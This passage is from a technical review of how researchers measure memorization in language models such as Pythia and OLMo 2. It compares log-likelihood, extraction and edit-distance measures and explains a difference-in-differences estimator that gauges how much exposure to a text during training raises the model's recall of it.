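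*CheckMIABench* drew its seen Pythia texts from the whole run up to step 97,000, so about three quarters of them came more than 25,000 steps before the checkpoint. Lesci and colleagues found that memorization had declined to a plateau by that distance, with none detectable in the 70-million-parameter model. Texts from the last 1,000 steps would have provided a stronger test of whether exposure has any effect.

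Other research on the same model families has found such effects. Kuditipudi and colleagues examined more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models and found a significant correlation between log-likelihood and training order in most of them. *CheckMIABench* notes that membership tests may still work on some kinds of text, such as GitHub code, and that Hayes and colleagues succeeded with a stronger method that requires training many additional models.

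The 2.8-billion-parameter result deserves little weight, given doubts about which corpus that model trained on. Lesci and colleagues left this size out of their own study because of a possible mismatch between the checkpoints and the data order.

The membership results rule out large exposure effects on typical texts long after exposure. They are compatible with small average effects, larger effects soon after exposure, and strong memorization of a few texts. We would also expect these results if the model had already learned part of the unseen texts from other sources.

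### Unseen texts that the model has partly learned

A comparison between seen and unseen texts assumes that training on one text doesn't affect the outcome for another. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference. Taken literally, the assumption is always false for a language model, because every update changes parameters that the model uses for all text. Much of this interference is harmless. If a batch makes the model better at English in general, the model's predictions improve on seen and unseen texts alike, and the improvement cancels out of the comparison.

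Specific overlap is a bigger problem. An unseen news report may quote an earlier one, appear in a slightly different version on another site, or describe an event the model has already read about. Pythia's deduplicated corpus still contains many of these cases because Biderman and colleagues removed only near-duplicate documents. Using validation texts doesn't avoid the problem. *CheckMIABench* cites Duan and colleagues' finding of substantial overlap between the Pile's training and validation sets.

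Suppose that the first exposure to a text raises its log-likelihood by 10 and a second copy adds only 4. Suppose also that for one in five texts, the model has already trained on another copy. The shuffle makes this share the same among seen and unseen texts, so the unseen texts have gained 2 on average and the seen texts 10.8. The estimated effect is therefore 8.8, which is the correct average effect of one more exposure in this corpus, but lower than the effect of 10 on a text that the model had never seen in any form.

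The clearest sign of such overlap is memorization before the recorded exposure. For texts from steps 60,001 to 61,000, a researcher can give the step 60,000 checkpoint the opening of each text and see whether it produces the rest word for word. If the continuation includes names or numbers that the model was unlikely to guess, the model has probably already trained on a copy, or the recorded step is wrong. Software licenses and other standard wording will cause false alarms, so the researcher would then search the earlier batches for the same tokens.

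Group averages can hide duplicate texts in the training data. Roth and Sant'Anna suggest pretending that treatment began earlier than it did and checking that the estimated effect is zero. In a training run, this would detect a wrong step number, because the group's average would improve too soon. It wouldn't detect duplicates, because they are equally common in the comparison group, so the estimate could be zero even if half the texts had them.

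Removing the copies helps, but only if the researcher treats both groups the same way. *MIMIR*, another membership benchmark, removes unseen texts that overlap with the training data but leaves similar texts in the seen group. According to *CheckMIABench*, Meeus and colleagues could tell the groups apart from word counts alone, with an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits. A rule that drops any text with an earlier copy is also uneven, because late texts have more of the corpus before them and so are more likely to be dropped. It is safer to drop every text that has a close copy anywhere in the corpus. That rule doesn't depend on order, so the remaining texts are still exchangeable.

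If copies are too common to drop, a researcher can treat all the copies of a text as one unit and compare only texts with the same number of copies. Shared facts are harder to handle because no search will find every paraphrase. It is then best to report the result as the effect of one more exposure, or to choose texts whose details are unlikely to appear anywhere else.

### Checklist

1. Find out from the code and configuration what the developers shuffled, and use that as the unit of analysis.
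2. Compare texts only within one stage and one shuffle. If the developers sorted the text, compare only texts close to the same checkpoint.
3. Take the seen and unseen groups from the same shuffle where possible. If the comparison group comes from a validation set, explain why parallel trends should hold on the chosen scale.
4. Compare the groups' sources, lengths and wording, as well as their difficulty under a model that trained in a different order. Report the margin of error with each result.
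5. Check for memorization before the recorded exposure, one text at a time.
6. Remove close copies from both groups by a rule that ignores timing, then repeat the balance tests.

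## Choosing how to measure memorization

Once the early and late texts are comparable, the researcher has to choose how to measure memorization, and the choice can change the result. This may explain why Biderman and colleagues found that training order hardly matters when they tested for word-for-word reproduction, while later studies that used log-likelihood found an effect of recency.

### What each measure detects

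Log-likelihood reflects even small changes in prediction, so it works well for averages over many texts, but it doesn't show where in a text the change occurred. Raising the probability of each digit in a ten-digit phone number from 0.1 to nearly 1 adds about 23 to the log-likelihood. Making every token of a 2,048-token sequence 1.1% more likely adds about the same amount, but only the first change would let anyone recover the phone number.

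Exact extraction tests whether the model can reproduce a passage. The researcher gives it the first $k$ tokens of a training text, has it generate the next $\ell$ tokens by greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token), and checks whether they match the original. The result for each text is binary. A match on a long, unusual passage is strong evidence of memorization and bears directly on privacy and copyright.

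Because extraction gives a yes-or-no result, it is sensitive to tiny changes near the threshold. If the probability of one token in the passage falls from 0.51 to 0.49 between checkpoints while a rival token's rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the text is no longer extractable, although its log-likelihood has fallen by only 0.04. A text can also become much easier to predict without crossing the threshold.

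Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, argue that a single greedy attempt is unreliable for another reason, which is that people usually sample from a model and get different outputs from the same prompt. Their alternative uses the probability of generating the passage. For a prompt $p$ and a continuation $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, this is

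$$\Pr(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the probability of each token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If each of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always reproduces the passage, but ordinary sampling does so only 3.4% of the time. The logarithm of this product is the log-likelihood of the continuation, so one calculation can serve both purposes.

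Graded overlap gives partial credit. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, prompt with 32 tokens, generate 64 more and compute the Levenshtein distance from the original, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. In one example, the original is a website's disclaimer. At step 10,000, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced most of a sentence and then began repeating that a friend was a teacher. At step 15,000, it finished the sentence correctly, then disclaimed any connection with the Coca-Cola Company. Exact extraction would score both attempts as failures. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes it as common for output to start with memorized text and then diverge.

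Graded overlap is noisy because one wrong token in generated text changes the context for everything after it, so a small change in the model can still produce a large change in the score. Log-likelihood avoids this because the model generates nothing and scores each token given the true tokens before it.

Turning a graded score into a yes or no requires a cutoff, and there may be no natural one. In *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, Leybzon and Kervadec (2024) studied the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and found that 2.19% of 32-token endings matched exactly. Allowing about 4 changed characters raised the share to 2.5%, but reaching 5% required allowing 33, roughly a quarter of a typical ending. The share rose smoothly with the cutoff, and they concluded that the distance is best treated as continuous.

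| Measure | Best at detecting | Main source of noise | Hidden assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Small average changes | Differences in difficulty between texts | The comparison texts show how prediction would have gone without the exposure |
| Exact extraction | Passages the model can reproduce in full | Tiny changes near the threshold | The model would never reproduce an unseen text |
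| Graded overlap | Partial or slightly altered copies | One wrong token derailing the rest | Ordinary predictability would not produce that much overlap |

### Whether the model would have reproduced the text anyway

Lesci and colleagues show that extraction estimates counterfactual memorization under the assumption that the model would not have reproduced the text without training on it. The outcome is 1 if the model reproduces the text and 0 if it doesn't, so the assumption is that $Y_c(x; \infty) = 0$ for every extractable text. They consider this reasonable for long, complex strings but not for short or simple ones.

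Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the assumption on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction would have happened without training on those passages. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% comes from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The 32-token endings common in research on Pythia fall between these two lengths.

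Cooper and colleagues detected more memorization by measuring probabilities than by greedy decoding. They set a probability threshold that only about 0.1% of unseen passages should pass. For 50-token endings, it was 0.0000089, or an average of about 0.79 per token. The share of training passages above the threshold exceeded that 0.1% by 2.64 percentage points, and this excess was more than three times the greedy extraction rate. The gap can be much larger for famous books. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, they found evidence of memorization for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but the model would be likely to reproduce only 12.3% of it word for word within 100,000 attempts.

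Researchers disagree about which texts count as unseen. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) collected texts that a model could complete, removed every training sequence that shared a long enough run of tokens with them, and retrained the model. The new model could still complete some of the texts, which the paper attributes to shorter overlaps that remained in the data and to text that is easy to predict. Cooper and colleagues object that a model has effectively trained on a text if it has trained on a near-duplicate, so such completions are still memorization.

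A researcher who uses extraction to study timing doesn't have to determine whether near-duplicates or easy wording explain a given extraction, because both are equally common among seen and unseen texts from the same shuffle. The researcher can measure the extraction rate in each group and subtract the unseen rate from the seen rate.

Subtracting the baseline can reverse a finding. Most studies of extraction report that models memorize a text more when the training data contains more copies of it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), which brought the counterfactual definition to language models, reports the opposite relationship. Removing one of many copies barely changes how well the model predicts the text, so the text's counterfactual memorization is low even if the model can reproduce it verbatim.

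### The Poisson test on Pythia

Biderman and colleagues hypothesized that a model would memorize later texts more, because it had less time to absorb them into its general representation of language. They prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. They then divided the sequences, in training order, into groups of 512 and counted the memorized ones in each.

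They used a quantile plot to compare these counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in an interval if the events are independent and happen at a constant rate. The fit was very close for both versions of the Pile, which they took as evidence that order hardly matters.

A quantile plot is a poor way to look for a trend because reordering the 512-sequence groups would not change the plot. A trend can appear only indirectly, by making the counts more spread out than a Poisson distribution predicts.

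An illustrative calculation shows how small that extra spread can be. Suppose each group contains 5 memorized sequences on average, and the rate climbs steadily from 10% below average at the start of training to 10% above it at the end, or from 4.5 to 5.5. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. The drift adds the variance of the rate itself, which is the square of its range divided by 12:

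$$\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{5 + 1^2/12}{5} \approx 1.02.$$

The share of groups with ten or more memorized sequences would rise from 3.2% to 3.3%. Nobody would notice this on a quantile plot.

Comparing the two halves of the run would reveal the same drift easily. A full Pythia run contains 286,000 groups of 512. The average count would be 4.75 in the first half and 5.25 in the second, and the standard error of the difference is

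$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 5}{143{,}000}} \approx 0.008.$$

The difference of 0.5 is therefore about 60 standard errors. Even a drift from 0.5% below average to 0.5% above would produce a difference of about three standard errors. A formal test of the variance would also detect the 10% drift, at about six standard errors, but it wouldn't show whether the rate had risen, fallen or varied for some other reason.

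This calculation shows that the quantile plot has little power to detect a gradual trend, but it doesn't show that Pythia had one. A researcher could check by plotting the memorization rate against the training step. At an average of 5 per group, every 1,000 steps would contain about 10,000 memorized sequences, with a random error of about 1%. The plot would also show any jump confined to the last few thousand steps, which a comparison of halves would dilute.

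Even if that line were flat, recency could still matter for most text. Duan and colleagues find that repeated sequences make up the majority of what models memorize, and *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a sequence needs a non-trivial number of repetitions before a model can reproduce it verbatim. When a model has trained on twenty copies of a license, the timing of any one copy makes little difference. The extraction counts could therefore be nearly constant even if the model gets worse over time at predicting texts it trained on only once, as Lesci and colleagues found.

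### When OLMo's texts became extractable

Leybzon and Kervadec followed extraction through a whole training run. They took the first 64 tokens of about 500 documents from each of OLMo's 2,418 data files. After removing duplicates, they had 1,205,572 sequences, which they tested at 112 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart, again with 32 tokens as the prompt and 32 as the target. The final model could complete 26,423 of the sequences, or 2.19%, while 3.7% were extractable at one or more checkpoints.

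Texts constantly moved in and out of the extractable group. Three quarters of the way through training, 24,687 were extractable. Of these, 4,722 had not been extractable at the previous checkpoint, and 4,538 were no longer extractable at the next. Only 129 of the 4,722 had never been extractable before, and all but 102 of the 4,538 became extractable again later, so almost none of this change was new learning or permanent loss. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which tracks extraction through two runs of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, also describes natural variation between checkpoints. A researcher who tests extraction at only one checkpoint will therefore mistake some of this fluctuation for forgetting.

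Half of the texts that the final model could complete were first extractable within the first 6% of training. Leybzon and Kervadec take this and related results as evidence that models memorize more of what they see early, and tentatively advise developers to put sensitive data in the middle of the run. But they couldn't find OLMo's training order, so they didn't know when the model had trained on any of these texts. Their results show when a text became extractable, but are little evidence of how the timing of exposure affects memorization. They acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

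The first trained checkpoint suggests that many of the texts were extractable before their recorded exposure. By step 5,000, the model had covered about 1.1% of its corpus. If the shuffle spread the sampled texts evenly, it had trained on roughly 13,500 of them, yet 3,096 of the sampled texts were already extractable. If the recorded exposures explained all of these, the model would have memorized almost a quarter of the sampled texts it had trained on, about ten times the rate at the end of training. It is much more likely that the model had trained on similar text elsewhere or could predict the wording without having memorized it.

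*The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives a reason to expect this. Many of the texts that stayed extractable for most of the run were templates, such as directory pages that repeat the same sentences with a different business name and address. Deduplication leaves them in place because no two are identical.

Extraction also overrepresents some kinds of text and underrepresents others. Leybzon used a language model to sort the texts into categories, with some errors. News made up 7.15% of a random sample but only 0.22% of the texts that the final model could complete. That implies an extraction rate for news of about 0.07%, roughly one-thirtieth of the overall rate, so a researcher studying how models remember news reports would have very few extracted texts to count. License and copyright notices made up 1.38%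 of the random sample but 6.95% of the texts the model could complete.

Leybzon and Kervadec repeated the analysis on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and found similar but weaker patterns, with 0.47% of texts extractable at the end. They did this partly to check whether the learning rate explained the patterns, because they believed Pythia's was constant. But it warmed up and then declined, as Lesci and colleagues describe, so the replication can't rule out the schedule as an explanation. The Pythia sample came from known points in the training order, but their charts still group the texts by when they became extractable.

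### Texts that reappear without another exposure

Leybzon and Kervadec were puzzled that a model could recover a text it seemed to have lost, since they saw no obvious cause other than training on the text again. Duan and colleagues looked for recoveries that occurred without further training on the text. They used the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and Amber-7B, another open model with a public data order. They selected texts from early in training that the models had seen only once and that didn't compress well, which excludes most lists and simple patterns.

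Duan and colleagues measured Levenshtein distance for Pythia every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000. Individual scores rose and fell, but the average showed no clear trend, and the spread between texts didn't grow as it would if each score were drifting at random. For some texts, the model's output was more than 50 edits (out of 64 tokens) from the original at step 10,000, but fewer than 10 edits away at some point in the next 10,000 steps. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization, meaning that the information is still in the model's parameters even though the usual prompt doesn't bring it out.

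To test this, they added a small amount of random noise to every parameter of the step 10,000 model, repeated this 200 times and kept the best completion for each text. This recovered many of the texts that the model would later reproduce without added noise. It didn't work for texts from the same period that never became reproducible, or for texts the model had not yet seen. Sampling 200 completions from the unaltered model at each of four levels of randomness didn't work reliably either. However, the hidden texts had a much lower loss than the others, so log-likelihood could detect memories that extraction missed.

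The claim that the models saw these texts only once depends on how the search defined a repeat. Duan and colleagues looked for matching runs of at least 30 tokens, which would miss a template whose details change more often than every 30 tokens. One example is an automated reply from an Ubuntu support channel. At later checkpoints, the model's completion reads like another version of this reply, which the model had probably seen in other chat logs. The comparison with unseen texts doesn't rule out repeated exposure, because the researchers chose the latent texts, but not the unseen ones, for becoming reproducible later. A stricter control would use texts that became reproducible before their recorded exposure and check whether noise recovers them just as well.

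Even if near-copies explain some of the recoveries, a failed extraction is weak evidence that the effect of an exposure has disappeared. Log-likelihood is the better main outcome for estimating how that effect changes over time. Scoring only the tokens after a fixed prompt makes log-likelihood directly comparable with extraction. If extraction is the main outcome, as it may be in a privacy study, researchers should use endings of about 50 tokens, test several neighboring checkpoints and report the extraction rate for unseen texts from the same shuffle.

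## Estimating the effect of exposure with difference-in-differences

Suppose that a group of texts has an average log-likelihood of −5,000 just before a model trains on them and −4,940 just after. Some of that gain would have happened anyway, because the model is getting better at predicting all text. Lesci and colleagues estimate that part by measuring the change in log-likelihood on texts that the model never trains on, and subtract it from the gain. They adapted the method from Callaway and Sant'Anna's *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), which examines how minimum-wage increases affected teenage employment when US states introduced them at different dates.

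### From one difference to two

Let $G(x)$ be the step at which the model trained on sequence $x$, with $G(x) = \infty$ for a held-out sequence. For each treatment step $g$ and checkpoint $c$, the aim is to estimate $\tau_{g,c}$, the average effect of that training on the sequences with $G(x) = g$. This effect is the group's average log-likelihood at checkpoint $c$, $\bar{Y}_c(g)$, minus the average of $Y_c(x; \infty)$, the log-likelihood each sequence would have had without the training. The first average is easy to compute, but the second has to be estimated from other texts.

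The simplest substitute is the held-out average at the same checkpoint. If chance alone decided which sequences were held out, the two groups would have the same expected score without training, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_c(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = g\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_c(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = \infty\,\right].$$

This gives the difference estimator, $\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_c(\infty)$. Some invented numbers show how it can go wrong:

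| | Before training on the group | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained group | −5,000 | −4,940 | +60 |
| Held-out group | −5,010 | −4,970 | +40 |
| Difference | +10 | +30 | +20 |

After training, the trained group's log-likelihood is 30 nats higher than the other group's. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms.) But it was already 10 nats higher before the model trained on it, so those 10 can't be memorization. Subtracting them leaves 20 nats over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.01 nats per token, which makes each token about 1% more probable.

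The difference-in-differences estimator does this subtraction for any group and checkpoint:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \left(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\right) - \left(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\right),$$

where $g-1$ is the last checkpoint before the model trains on the group. It depends on no anticipation and parallel trends. In symbols, no anticipation requires that for every checkpoint $c < g$, before the training happens,

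$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_c(x; g) \mid G(x) = g\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_c(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = g\,\right].$$

Parallel trends requires equal average improvement in the two groups without the training:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = g\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = \infty\,\right].$$

Under the no-anticipation assumption, the trained group's score of −5,000 at the earlier checkpoint is also what it would have scored if the model were never going to train on it. Under the parallel-trends assumption, it would then have gained 40, like the held-out group, and reached −4,960, which is the missing term. Its actual score is −4,940, which is 20 higher.

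Subtracting the earlier score also usually makes the estimate more precise. Lesci and colleagues show that if a text's scores at the two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference-in-differences estimate is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the simple difference, so it is smaller when $\rho$ is above 0.5. Suppose that sequences differ in log-likelihood with a standard deviation of 1,000 nats, and that there are 100 trained and 2,000 held-out sequences. The simple difference then has a standard error of about 102 nats, too large to detect an effect of 20 nats. With a correlation of 0.999 between checkpoints, the difference-in-differences estimate has a standard error of 4.6 nats. The correlation tends to fall as the checkpoints get further apart, so long-run effects are harder to measure than immediate ones.

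Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate each $\tau_{g,c}$ separately against unseen texts, rather than fitting one regression to all the data. Such a regression would have an adjustment for each text, an adjustment for each checkpoint and a single coefficient for the effect of exposure. That coefficient is a weighted sum of many different effects, and some of the weights can be negative because the regression uses texts that the model has already trained on as part of the comparison. If an earlier group is losing 5 nats to forgetting while a new group gains 20, comparing the two gives an effect of 25 instead of 20.

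### The panel and its error bars

Lesci and colleagues built a panel, the economists' term for repeated measurements of the same units. They grouped training sequences by the 1,000-step interval between checkpoints in which the sequences appeared. The group labeled 59,000, for example, contains the sequences from steps 58,001 to 59,000, and its baseline is the checkpoint at step 58,000. From the roughly one million sequences in each group, they picked 10 batches at random and 10 sequences from each batch, for a total of 100. The 143 groups in the full run gave them 14,300 training sequences, and they added 2,000 from the Pile's validation set.

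The main results cover 96 time points, from step 0 to step 95,000, so they include the first 95 groups. All scoring ran on a server with a single GPU.

The resulting table of estimates, with a row for each group and a column for each checkpoint, is the model's memorization profile. In 4,560 of its entries, the checkpoint comes at or after the group's exposure. Testing each of these separately at the 5% level would produce about 228 significant results even if the model had memorized nothing.

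Lesci and colleagues handle this with a bootstrap procedure from Callaway and Sant'Anna, whose intervals are meant to hold for the entire profile at once. The procedure repeatedly gives each sequence's contribution a random weight and records the largest standardized error in the table. It then makes the intervals wide enough to cover that largest error in, say, 95% of the repetitions. This also accounts for the errors of neighboring entries, which tend to be correlated because the entries share the same texts.

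The resulting cutoff is strict. If the 5% were split equally among 4,560 tests, an estimate would have to be 4.4 standard errors from zero to be significant. The bootstrap's cutoff is somewhat lower because the entries are correlated, but the 20-nat effect above, with its standard error of 4.6, would still only just pass. The published profiles leave non-significant entries blank, and the true effects for many of these entries may be several nats.

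### What the Pythia models retained

Instantaneous memorization is the effect at the first checkpoint after exposure, where $c = g$. Lesci and colleagues found it throughout the first pass, but more strongly in early groups than in later ones, and connect the decline to the falling learning rate. Membership inference offers some independent support. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested deduplicated Pythia checkpoints on texts from the 100 steps before each checkpoint. The attacks did little better than chance at the start, improved sharply within a few thousand steps, then gradually worsened over the rest of the pass.

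Persistent memorization is the effect at any later checkpoint. Lesci and colleagues summarized it by averaging the estimates with the same number of steps between exposure and checkpoint. The average fell at first and leveled off after about 25,000 steps. It was higher in larger models, and the 70-million-parameter model had no detectable persistent memorization.

The leveling-off may be an artifact of averaging over different groups at different distances from exposure. The average includes 70 groups at 25,000 steps after exposure, 35 at 60,000 steps, all from the first 35,000 steps of training, and five at 90,000 steps. If early groups retain more or less than later ones, this change in the groups included would by itself alter the shape of the average curve. Plotting the same groups at every distance would show whether the leveling-off is real. For instance, all the groups up to step 45,000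 can be followed for 50,000 steps.

By the end of the first pass, most of the immediate gain had disappeared. The profile's final column shows what remained, called residual memorization, which for many groups was not significantly different from zero. The groups trained on last were the most memorized. Lesci and colleagues call this a recency effect, tentatively attribute it to the learning-rate schedule, and suggest that developers put texts they don't want memorized in early batches. Some recency is built into this column, since the last group's residual memorization equals its instantaneous memorization. The column also measures memorization at step 95,000, before the second pass through the data.

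Models of different sizes have similar memorization profiles. Lesci and colleagues found from the correlations between them that the 410-million-parameter model's profile predicts the 12-billion-parameter model's well. The profiles of the 70- and 160-million-parameter models were less useful, perhaps because those two trained less stably. A high correlation means that memorization rises and falls in the same places, even if every effect is three times as big in the large model. A developer could therefore use a small model to find which part of a run is memorized most, but would need further calibration to predict how much the large model will memorize there.

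The estimated effects also depend on the outcome measure. Most of the 410-million-parameter model's instantaneous memorization did not show up when the outcome was the share of tokens predicted correctly instead of log-likelihood. The average rank of the correct token showed more of it, since rank also changes when the correct token moves, for example, from fifth place to third.

### A randomized test on OLMo 2

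In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (October 2026) checked this kind of estimate against a real counterfactual. They repeated the mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which covers the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining. Ai2 had already released a run of that stage with a known seed. The new run started from the same checkpoint and used the same data in the same order, except in the 0.2% of positions where the researchers inserted their own documents.

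They first arranged candidate documents in 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and how well the starting model predicted them. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert. The estimate then compares four log-likelihoods per pair, averaged per token:

$$\left(L_{\text{new}}(\text{inserted}) - L_{\text{Ai2}}(\text{inserted})\right) - \left(L_{\text{new}}(\text{held out}) - L_{\text{Ai2}}(\text{held out})\right).$$

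This has the same form as the estimator for Pythia, with Ai2's run in the place of the earlier checkpoint.

The main result comes from 4,832 pairs of documents that the researchers inserted once and that shared no run of 40 or more words with the earlier training data. Exposure raised log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token, with a standard error of 0.0004. Over 2,048 tokens, that would be about 45 nats. The effect is probably a little larger than for ordinary training text, because every inserted document began at the start of a training sequence. Kuditipudi and colleagues found in OLMo 7B that traces of training are strongest in the first tokens of a sequence.

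Banaei and colleagues also tracked the effect across checkpoints 1,000 updates apart. At the last checkpoint before insertion, the estimate was within 0.0011 of zero for documents from every part of the run, as the no-anticipation assumption requires. The estimate jumped after insertion and then decayed. About 68% of the first measured effect remained 1,000 to 2,000 updates after insertion, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Each update covers about 2.1 million tokens both in this stage and in Pythia, so the timescales are comparable. But this stage lasts only 23,852 updates, so it ends just before the point at which forgetting leveled off in Pythia.

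The recency effect was different at the final checkpoint, where documents inserted early in the stage were remembered about as well as those inserted late. Banaei and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate having fallen to zero. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models with test passages inserted at chosen phases of training, agrees more closely with the Pythia result, since passages inserted only early were less memorized at the end of training than those inserted late.

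Pythia also allows a replication. Van der Wal and colleagues list memorization as one use for their 45 additional runs, in which the same document appears at different steps depending on the seed. A researcher could compare results for the same passage when it appears early in one run and late in another, which would remove differences in difficulty between texts. However, the largest models in these runs have 410 million parameters, and little memorization persists at that size, so immediate effects would be more promising to study.

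### Choosing the comparison texts

The OLMo 2 experiment shows how much the estimated effect can depend on the comparison group. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from arXiv papers, and the new model got better at arXiv papers in general. arXiv papers that neither run had trained on gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the additional 0.0232 that a paper gained from being inserted. If the researchers had compared the inserted papers with unseen StackExchange posts, which gained only 0.0066, they would have estimated an effect of about 0.059, two and a half times the correct value.

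Pythia's training order is shuffled, so no source gets a sudden boost, but the held-out texts may still follow a different trend from the training texts. Lesci and colleagues confirmed with Pythia's developers that the Pile's validation set was never used for training. But EleutherAI deduplicated only the training data, so types of text with many copies are more common in the validation set. Suppose code's share of the held-out group is 5 percentage points higher, and between two checkpoints the model improves by 40 nats more on code than on everything else. The held-out average will then rise by 2 nats too much, making the estimate 2 nats too low. That hardly matters for an immediate effect of 20 nats, but it could hide a small residual effect. A bias in the other direction could make one appear where there is none.

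Near-copies of held-out texts in the training data can also bias the estimate, because the method subtracts what the model learns from them as though it were general improvement. Duan, Suri and colleagues searched the Pile's training set for every seven-word run in its test texts. On average, they found 32.5% of the runs in a Wikipedia text and 76.9% of those in a GitHub file. Much of this overlap is stock phrasing that training texts also share with each other, so it matters mainly if deduplication has made such phrasing less common in the training group.

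Both problems go away if the comparison texts come from the same shuffle. Callaway and Sant'Anna show that when a policy eventually reaches everyone, the units not yet treated can serve as the comparison group. In Pythia, these are the sequences that appear later in the first pass. For the group exposed at step 59,000, the panel contains 3,600 such sequences at the first checkpoint after exposure. By step 84,000, when the group's memorization should have leveled off, 1,100 remain. None remain at step 95,000, so this comparison can't be used to estimate residual memorization.

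For that last stretch, researchers have to rely on the validation texts, but they can first test whether those texts are a suitable comparison. Until step 90,000, the model has trained on neither the last five groups of the pass nor the validation texts, so the gap between their averages should stay constant. If it drifts by 2 nats between steps 60,000 and 90,000, a residual effect of 2 nats means very little. Callaway and Sant'Anna stress that no test can establish parallel trends after treatment begins, though data from earlier periods can count against the assumption. The test found evidence against it in their own minimum-wage data, and they advise caution about their results.

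### Why the estimates describe groups

A group's average can't be applied to each member. In the worked example, the trained texts would have gained 40 nats on average without the training, but one might have gained 200 and another might have lost 50. The held-out group provides no information about which texts would have gained more or less than the average.

An average effect of 20 nats could mean that every text gained 20, or that 2% of them gained 1,000 and the rest gained nothing. These cases have very different consequences for privacy. Comparing the whole distribution of changes in the two groups can partly distinguish them. If 3% of trained texts gained over 500 nats, against 1% of unseen texts from the same shuffle, then exposure raised the share of large gains by 2 percentage points, though the researcher can't tell which texts had large gains because of exposure. This comparison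 requires random timing, because the parallel trends assumption covers only the average change, not how changes are distributed.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the effect varied widely across pairs even with an almost ideal counterfactual. Its mean was 0.0221 nats per token and its standard deviation was 0.0309. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect the average effect 80% of the time. But when they tried to identify individual training documents, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, they caught only 3.8%.

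Exposure had a similar average effect on StackExchange posts and arXiv papers, at 0.0251 and 0.0232 nats per token. But with a separate threshold for each source, the researchers could identify 52% of the posts and only 5.5% of the papers, because score changes varied much more among unseen papers than among unseen posts.

Texts may also differ in how they are forgotten. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* simulated updates at Pythia's checkpoints and measured whether they raised or lowered the loss on particular sequences. Updates on other text tended to undo the memorization of sequences with more than five copies in the corpus, but on average had little effect in either direction on memorized sequences with fewer copies. The study used only 32 sequences of each kind, but if the pattern is general, a single forgetting curve for a mixed group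 will describe neither kind well.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* retrains models on many random subsets of the data to estimate the effect of exposure to each text, averaged over training runs. Pythia's checkpoints can instead be used to estimate the average effect across texts within a single run.

### What happens between checkpoints

Despite its name, instantaneous memorization in Pythia includes some forgetting, because the first checkpoint comes about 500 updates after exposure on average. Experiments with more frequent measurements show how the effect of exposure can change in that time. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted new facts into OLMo's training data and tested the model after every update. The probability of the correct answer jumped as soon as the model trained on a fact, then fell until the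 fact appeared again. *Train Once, Answer All* replaced whole batches in a new run of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The loss on a replaced batch kept falling for about 25 steps after the model trained on it, then climbed back toward the loss of a model that had never seen the batch. The paper tentatively attributes the continued fall to the optimizer's momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next ones.

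A researcher can recover some of this from Pythia without new training, because the exact step at which the model saw each sequence is known. All sequences from steps 58,001 to 59,000 share the same baseline and the same first checkpoint after exposure, but the number of updates between exposure and that checkpoint varies from 0 to 999. Sorting the sequences by step and averaging their gains within narrow bands of steps would trace the forgetting curve over the first 1,000 updates.

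The original panel's 100 sequences per group are too few for this, but the last 20 steps before a checkpoint contain 20,480. With the invented figures used earlier, the standard error of their average gain would be about 0.3 nats, before adding the error from the comparison group, which would also need more than 2,000 sequences. Repeating this at other checkpoints would show whether the steepness of the first drop varies during training. Each sequence appears at only one point on such a curve, so the curve compares different texts at different ages and relies on the shuffle to make them comparable.

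## Testing a finished model for traces of its training order

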